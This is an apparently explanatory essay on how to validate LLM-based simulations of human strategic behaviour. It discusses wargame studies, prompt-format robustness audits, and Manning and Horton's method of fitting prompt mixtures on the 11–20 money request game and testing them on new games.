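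For the same reason, the variation between games does not measure real-world probabilities. Part of it comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1, the nations in Elbaum and Panter's games had escalation scores from about 1 to 12. When the researchers lowered it to 0.01, the range narrowed to about 1 to 5 and the average fell by 48%. The real chance of war does not depend on this setting. If 30 of 100 simulated ceasefires collapse, the team has learned how often they collapse with this model under these rules and settings. The team would need separate evidence that the simulated players respond as real ones do to treat 30% as a forecast.

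### Human experts and simulated players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM players with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 available actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and these differences varied by model.

The simulated players' aggressiveness and the number of actions they took also depended on whether the model wrote out a discussion among team members or stated the team's decision directly. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange. Changing the players' backgrounds and personal preferences did not produce the differences that the researchers saw among people, so a team of simulated players may be much less varied than their biographies suggest.

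Payne cites this study as evidence that LLMs are more aggressive than people. Since the amount of aggression changed with the method, the result applies to the models tested and the way they were run. Agreement on half of the actions is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of experts would agree.

Human play is also an imperfect standard. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage people to act when real leaders might wait, and that players' backgrounds and moods are hard to control. A model that matched human players exactly could reproduce these distortions. Comparing simulated players with human players is still useful for finding where they differ, which repeated games between models cannot show.

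### Testing changes that should not matter

The ceasefire team's result could hold over a thousand games but disappear when someone reformats the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

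The researchers described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing character in plain prose, in a bulleted list and in a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats. Another model's rate differed by only 1 point between the same two. Testing a prompt format on one model therefore cannot show that it is harmless for another.

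This matters for Payne's findings because GPT-5.2 was one of his players. His briefing gave it a leader's biography, a list of traits and a table-like summary of military strength, and he interpreted its restraint as a result of training. That may be right, but the format of the briefing could also have affected how restrained it was. The size of any effect is unknown, because cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is very different from a decision about nuclear weapons.

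Ye and colleagues call for robustness audits, in which researchers deliberately vary reasonable choices in a simulation and report which results hold and how much they change. The PIMMUR audit, by contrast, looked for features that could bias a simulation. Some variations in a robustness audit affect only presentation, such as using synonyms or reordering equivalent instructions. Others alter the design, such as what players remember, who interacts with whom, or the model itself. In a second simulation, of a social media network, changing who was connected to whom and who held the most connected positions significantly altered the measured polarization.

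An audit of Payne's game could start by changing how much of the past players can see. Players saw their opponent's last five turns, while major betrayals stayed in view for longer and faded by about 15% a turn. Payne based this on research into human memory, but a ten-turn record would also be reasonable and might change how much players trusted each other. The audit could then let one side move first, instead of having both move simultaneously as in the original. It could also drop the requirement that players explain how their action relates to the move they expect from the opponent. That requirement may encourage them to match an attack they have only predicted.

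The number of games needed to test every combination grows quickly. Five design choices with three versions each give 243 combinations, so playing each one 30 times would take 7,290 games. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. An exploratory study should at least show that its result does not depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. A claim about why something happens also needs tests of memory, interaction rules and the simulated environment, and policy advice needs the most testing.

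By that standard, Elbaum and Panter go too far when they conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model in one scenario. They argue that the model was a hard test because it lacked safety training. But a model that responds well to a calming instruction in a two-week game may respond differently when it is losing and has one turn left, as in Payne's games.

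## Building agents on one game and testing them on others

A simulated player can pass a robustness audit and still behave unlike people. Researchers with records of human behaviour can adjust the player's instructions until its choices match, but this risks overfitting to the setting the records came from. Manning and Horton developed a method to reduce this risk. Their simulated players, which they call agents, are copies of GPT-4o with short instructions about how to think.

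In a dictator game, where one person divides a sum with another, the prompts "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" and "you are self-interested but fair" can fit the gifts from $20 equally well. A second game with only $5 to divide distinguishes them, because the first prompt's offers would exceed the whole sum.

Testing on more games is stricter because a motive might fit the records from games played with $1, $5, $20 and $100, while no fixed range of dollar amounts can.

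### Fitting a mixture of instructions

The method begins with a theory of what drives behaviour in the games of interest, such as how people weigh their own gain against fairness in the dictator game. The researcher turns the theory into a list of candidate instructions and has the model play one game many times with each. Manning and Horton start from a theory because an enormous number of instructions could produce gifts between $6 and $9, and a search through all possible instructions would keep finding ones that match by accident.

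A single instruction seldom fits, because people differ. The researcher therefore looks for the best mixture. Let *P* be the distribution of human choices, *Qᵢ* the distribution that the model produces with instruction *i*, and *wᵢ* the share of agents that receive this instruction. The method chooses the weights that minimise

*d*(*P*, *w*₁*Q*₁ + *w*₂*Q*₂ + … + *wₙQₙ*),

where *d* is a measure of the distance between two distributions. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.

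In the invented example below, people with $20 give $6, $8 or $10, and there are two candidate instructions.

| Players | Give $6 | Give $8 | Give $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Agents told "you are self-interested but fair" | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Agents told "you want equal shares" | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Two thirds fair, one third equal | 50% | 30% | 20% |

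One way to measure the distance between the mixture and people is to compare cumulative percentages. Among people, 50% give $6 or less and 80% give $8 or less. With half of each kind of agent, the figures are 37.5% and 70%, which are 12.5 and 10 points too low. With weights of two thirds and one third, the mixture matches people exactly, which rarely happens with real data.

The researcher then fixes the weights and has the same mixture of agents play a related game for which human records also exist. If the mixture predicts human play in that game better than the model does without added instructions, there is some reason to trust it in games without records. A researcher who keeps revising the instructions until the agents pass this check has fitted them to the second game too, and needs a third game to test them.

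### The 11–20 money request game

Manning and Horton's main example is a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to measure how many steps ahead people think (*The 11–20 Money Request Game*, 2012). Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, the largest certain amount. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 does better by asking for 19, which brings 39 shekels if the guess is right. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the theory of level-k reasoning, a level-0 player makes the obvious choice, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and a level-2 player responds to level 1.

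Game theory's standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players of this game have to randomise, because a predictable player is easy to undercut. Requesting 20 always brings 20 shekels. Requesting 19 brings 19 plus a chance of the bonus, so it also averages 20 if the other player requests 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. By the same reasoning, the other player must request 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, 16 with 25% and 15 with the remaining 25%.

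Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reasoning | 6–9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

About three quarters of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Most of them explained the choice by steps of reasoning, for example that many people would expect others to request 20 and would therefore request 19. Students who chose lower numbers often described them as guesses, so a request of 12 is not good evidence of eight steps of thought. The students wrote these explanations after choosing, and some may have worked out their reasons only then.

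### Theory-based and arbitrary instructions

Manning and Horton first had GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without added instructions. It asked for 19 shekels 87% of the time, so its answers varied far less than the students' did. They then wrote ten candidate instructions, mostly about levels of thinking, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker."

The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to that instruction and 34% to one that covered levels 0 to 5. Another 11% went to agents that picked randomly from the lower numbers, and most of the rest to level-0 agents. The mixture resembles Arad and Rubinstein's best-fitting model, which combined levels 0 to 3 with random choices.

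To report the fit, Manning and Horton use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *P*(*y*) log[*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)],

where *P*(*y*) is the share of people who chose *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the predicted share. It is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when people often make choices that the prediction treats as nearly impossible. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3.

The test used two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also given to students. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus, so asking for a lower number costs nothing extra. Students played both versions differently from the original, most often choosing 19. Without refitting, the mixture reduced the divergence from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version and from 0.93 to 0.15 in the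 costless one.

For comparison, Manning and Horton fitted three sets of instructions that had nothing to do with strategic reasoning. One told agents they were historical figures. The fitting procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and the rest to Confucius, but the divergence in the original game was still 2.16. Another set used the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and did no better, with a divergence of 2.36.

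The last set had ten instructions, each telling an agent to always pick a particular number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these agents matched the students perfectly in the original game. In the variants, they picked the same numbers and predicted the students' choices worse than the unmodified model did. They are the extreme case of overfitting to a setting, and they would have ranked first if tested only on the original game.

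### Games nobody had played

Both variants were published in 2012, so the results could have been in GPT-4o's training data. Manning and Horton therefore made four new games. Three used the rules of the earlier versions with numbers from 1 to 10, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. The agents played first, and then 955 people recruited through the website Prolific played one game each.

The level-based mixture reduced the divergence from the human choices by 53% to 73% compared with the unmodified model. Each arbitrary set failed to beat the unmodified model in at least two of the four games. The agents told to pick numbers from 11 to 20 were bound to fail because the new games did not allow those numbers.

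In two of the games, the mixture also predicted the new players' choices better than the students' original choices did, after Manning and Horton shifted the students' choices down to the 1–10 scale. The comparison changes both the game and the population, and Israeli students and Prolific workers may reason differently. It still suggests that simulating a new game can predict play better than copying the closest available human data.

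The size of the improvement depends somewhat on the measure. The unmodified model did slightly better in one of the four games on the earth mover's distance, which is how far the predicted choices would have to move along the number line to match the human ones.

Manning and Horton also tried the method on games about sharing money, with a smaller gain. They rated each agent from 1 to 10 on self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern about the total payoff, and fitted these ratings to six published dictator games. In eight new three-player games, the average error in the share of people choosing an option fell by about a fifth, from 25.9 to 20.6 percentage points. Agents rated instead on love of the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability had an average error of 26.4 points.

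### A family of 883,320 games

Four games is a small sample, and the researchers chose them. For a larger test, Manning and Horton wrote a template for games in which two players each choose a number. The games differ in the lowest and highest numbers allowed, the points a player receives for each number, the size of a bonus, and the rule for earning it. Some rules reward matching the other player's number, and others reward undercutting it or making the sum of the two numbers even. The combinations give 883,320 different games.

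Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. For the agents, they used the same level-based mixture they had built months earlier from the 108 students' choices.

Manning and Horton compared the agents with the unmodified model, with equilibrium play, and with the cognitive hierarchy model. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k theory, level-0 players choose at random and each higher level responds to a mixture of all the lower ones. The model requires an estimate of the average number of steps people think ahead, and they took the value 1.5 from earlier research. Many of the games had several equilibria, and one had more than 10,000, so they used a standard procedure to select one equilibrium for each game.

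The score compares the probability *A*(*y*) that the agents gave each human choice *y* with the probability *B*(*y*) from a rival prediction. The researchers average log *A*(*y*) − log *B*(*y*) within each game, and then across games. Exponentiating the result gives a typical ratio of *A*(*y*) to *B*(*y*). If the agents give 20% to one person's choice and 5% to another's, and the rival gives 10% to both, the ratios are 2 and ½, so the typical ratio is 1.

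If a prediction gives zero probability to even one choice that a player makes, its score becomes infinitely bad. Manning and Horton prevent this by assuming that players choose at random some of the time, 20% in the main analysis. They don't add this randomness to the cognitive hierarchy model, because about 22% of its players already choose at random. The table shows, for three levels of assumed randomness, how many times as much probability the agents typically gave to people's actual choices as each rival did.

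| Rival prediction | 5% random | 20% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| Equilibrium | 2.52 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The agents scored better in every comparison, but the size of their lead over equilibrium depends heavily on the assumed randomness. Most of the selected equilibria put all their probability on one number, so they score very badly unless the analysis assumes many random choices.

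At 20% randomness, the agents' lead over a prediction that spreads its probability evenly (the last row) is smaller than their lead over the unmodified model, the cognitive hierarchy model or equilibrium. The even spread therefore beats those three, by factors of about 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 respectively. Part of the agents' success may come from spreading their choices more widely, as a varied set of people would. But they must also have had some information about which numbers people prefer, because they beat the even spread.

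The equilibrium is better than the agents for predicting the single most likely choice, though the agents are better for predicting the whole range of behaviour. The number that the equilibrium made most likely matched 30.4% of people's choices, compared with 28.5% for the cognitive hierarchy model, 24.3% for the agents and 16.8% for the unmodified model. A random pick would match about 9%. The agents were slightly ahead when Manning and Horton counted each prediction's three most likely numbers.

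The cognitive hierarchy model was also at a disadvantage because Manning and Horton fitted their agents to the students' choices but took the model's average of 1.5 steps from other experiments. Arad and Rubinstein had estimated an average of 2.36 for the same students. Using the same data for both methods would have been fairer, though the higher average might have lowered the model's score because it also means fewer random players.

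### What random sampling supports

Manning and Horton did not have to test all 883,320 games, because the average lead in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average lead across all of them. For the comparison with the unmodified model, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.48 to 1.59.

The precision depends mainly on the number of games. Write Λ(*x*) for the agents' true lead in game *x*, *V* for the variation between people's scores within a game, and *m* for the number of people who played it. With *n* games, the variance of the estimated average is

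[variance of Λ across games + average of (*V*/*m*)]/*n*.

Adding players per game shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding games shrinks the whole expression. Three people per game can therefore be enough to estimate the average across games, although they provide little information about any one game.

The guarantee covers only this family of games. The confidence interval does not apply to games with three players, several rounds or a conversation, because they could not have been sampled. A better average also does not mean better predictions in every game. The agents predicted people's choices better than the unmodified model in 71.5% of games and probably predict some of the rest worse, though three players per game are too few to identify which. Manning and Horton found that a counting error had made their sampling slightly uneven, but this should hardly matter because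 the agents' lead varied little between types of game.

The ceasefire team could sample in the same way. It could list every combination of ten levels of monitoring, five offers of land and four deadlines, then have people play a random 50 of the 200 resulting games. If its agents predicted those players well, the team could expect similar accuracy on average across the other 150. The test would not justify the same expectation about real ceasefires, because nobody can list all possible ceasefires and draw from them at random.

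### Generated levels in video games

Researchers who train AI agents on video games had already used large families of settings to detect overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. This technique, procedural generation, lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others from the same generator. An agent that has memorised where the obstacles are will fail on the new levels. A later collection, Procgen, extended the approach to 16 games.

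New levels can expose a shortcut only if the generator varies them in a way that makes the shortcut fail. If every level puts the coin at the far right, an agent can learn to run right without learning to look for the coin. Testing it on ten thousand new levels will not reveal this if the coin is always in the same place.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests LLM agents on text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or contrary to intuition. Half of the games generate different characters, objects or layouts for each attempt but keep the same rules. Agents can learn more slowly in these games, even though what they have learned about the rules still applies. The best human players scored higher than any agent and recovered more often from setbacks.

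Social skills are harder to test this way because there is no simple generator of new social situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) argues that existing tests do not measure how well agents' social abilities carry over to new situations. It proposes testing whether agents cooperate in text scenarios that they have not practised and in which participants' interests partly conflict. A good result in these scenarios would still need a separate comparison with behaviour outside them, just as a good result in Freeciv would need one with real events.

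### Whether a theory encodes the answer

In the original 11–20 game, an agent told to think two levels ahead is almost no different from a rebel told to attack in the sixth week. A level-2 player requests 18, so the instruction amounts to "request 18", and a simulation that uses it cannot show that people reason in levels. The instruction also seems to break the PIMMUR rule against steering players towards the behaviour under study.

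Manning and Horton reply that the same instruction has to predict choices in games its writers had not seen. Suppose players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that many points, and both get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 4. If the obvious choice is 14, a level-1 player should choose 10, which brings 20 points. A level-2 player expects 10 and should choose 14, which brings 24. The instruction that meant "two below the top" in the original game now leads to the top number. The agent has to work this out from the new rules, so the instruction does not contain the answer.

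This is a good reply when the purpose is prediction. The researchers fixed the agents' answers before collecting the human ones, and nothing in the instructions could have revealed what people would do. If the agents predict well, it does not matter for this purpose that a designer gave them a theory.

The reply is weaker when the purpose is to test the theory. Manning and Horton suggest that accurate predictions across many settings might be evidence that the theory explains human behaviour. But in *Noisy Introspection in the “11-20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2013) replicated Arad and Rubinstein's result in the basic game, then reported that level-k theory predicted no better than equilibrium in five very similar games. A rival theory, in which players make errors and expect others to make them too, predicted behaviour well.

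The agents might therefore succeed for reasons other than the truth of level-k theory. GPT-4o interprets the instruction about levels using everything else it learned about people, and each prompt also describes the agent as "a human being with all the cognitive biases". The large test did not include agents based on a rival theory, or the same ten instructions with equal weights, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the theory, from the fitted weights, or simply from giving different agents different instructions.

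The same distinction applies when researchers train a model on theories instead of putting them in a prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained models to imitate several kinds of theoretical listener, each of which uses a different formula to revise its beliefs after hearing a message. Models trained on a varied mixture of these listeners could also imitate listeners whose formulas used numbers outside the training range. The correct answers in this test came from the formulas, so the result shows that the models had learned to apply the theories, but not whether people follow them.

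The ceasefire team might instruct its agents with the theory that commanders attack when they expect to be attacked. An agent with this instruction would attack in some situations and wait in others, so the instruction alone would not determine the outcome. If the agents then predicted what human players did in new versions of the crisis, the team could use them to forecast how people would play further versions. But the team could not cite the agents' behaviour as evidence that fear causes attacks, because it had told them to act on fear.

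### Whether the agents vary as people do

All of Manning and Horton's results come from GPT-4o, and their mixture corrects for that model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) examined the same tendency in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. One of the games was a beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose 33.3, and one who expects others to reason that way should choose 22.2. In an early human experiment, the average choice was about 37, and people were spread over several levels of this reasoning.

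Each Qwen model instead mostly gave one or two numbers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 at every temperature. Raising the temperature generally spread a model's answers around its usual choice but did not produce the separate groups that appear among people. Teo concludes that each model behaves like a player with one fixed level of reasoning. But the levels partly depend on interpretation. The number 44.44 is not in the sequence that starts from 50, but it is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the largest model may have started from the highest possible number instead.

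Combining models with different sizes and settings came closer to human variety. On Teo's measure of spread, a single configuration scored 0.109, the combination 0.179 and people 0.200. Two groups with a similar spread can still make different choices, because their choices can vary around different numbers. Still, the result supports Manning and Horton's decision to give agents different instructions instead of running identical agents at a higher temperature.

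Their mixture did include more of the numbers people chose than the unmodified model did. In 86% of the sampled games, every person chose a number that at least one agent also chose, compared with 65% for the unmodified model. With about three people per game, this shows that the agents seldom missed a common choice, but it is weak evidence that they chose each number as often as people would.

### First attempts and repeated play

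Each person in Manning and Horton's experiments played a game once, so no one could learn from earlier rounds. This may matter little in the 11–20 game, because Lindner and Sutter found in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* that people's reasoning stayed shallow when they played it repeatedly. They also found that people played closer to equilibrium under time pressure, perhaps by coincidence, so even a first attempt depends on how much time people have.

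Repetition matters more when players respond to each other. Teo had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains from contributions while each contributor loses. In the human experiment Teo used for comparison, people gave 0.91 tokens less with each round. The models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size.

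When Teo told the largest model what others would contribute on average, it gave about half a token more for every extra token they gave, much as people do. But it did not adjust this way over the rounds, and at nearly every temperature it kept contributing in a round that the prompt identified as the last. An agent that matches people's first-round contributions may therefore predict their tenth-round contributions poorly.

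Teo's study is a working draft by one researcher and covers a single family of fairly small models. Teo notes that more capable models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round, so the best current systems may not fail in this way. The result is still a warning for the ceasefire team, whose commanders must respond to 90 days of events.

### How far to trust the result

Manning and Horton's study deserves more confidence than most simulation studies because they registered their agents and main analyses before collecting the human data. They therefore could not try many instructions on the new games and report only the best. They did not register the cognitive hierarchy comparison in advance, because they added it after readers had seen the paper.

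Registration still left some choices to Manning and Horton. They designed the family of games around the one game they had used to fit the agents, and most of the games are probably easier for those agents than an unrelated negotiation would be. They also declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes the simulation software they used, and Horton advises the AI developer Anthropic. These interests are a reason to want a replication by other researchers, with another model and a family of games that someone else designed, though they do not show that the results are wrong. Horton's website lists their paper as under revision for the economics journal *Econometrica*.

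Another model would need its own mixture weights. Ye and colleagues found that changing the prompt format could greatly alter one model's cooperation and barely affect another's, so a mixture that corrects for GPT-4o's tendencies could distort the behavior of a model with different ones.

A change of story may be an even harder test, because Manning and Horton's large family consists entirely of number games without stories. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested ten personas, or character descriptions, on three models in three games with the same structure but different stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. The personas described learning styles, which may affect choices less than an instruction about strategy would. But if stories affect strategic agents similarly, a mixture that predicts requests for points could fail when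 the same choice becomes a decision to fire on a checkpoint. The ceasefire team would have to include games with such stories in its validation.
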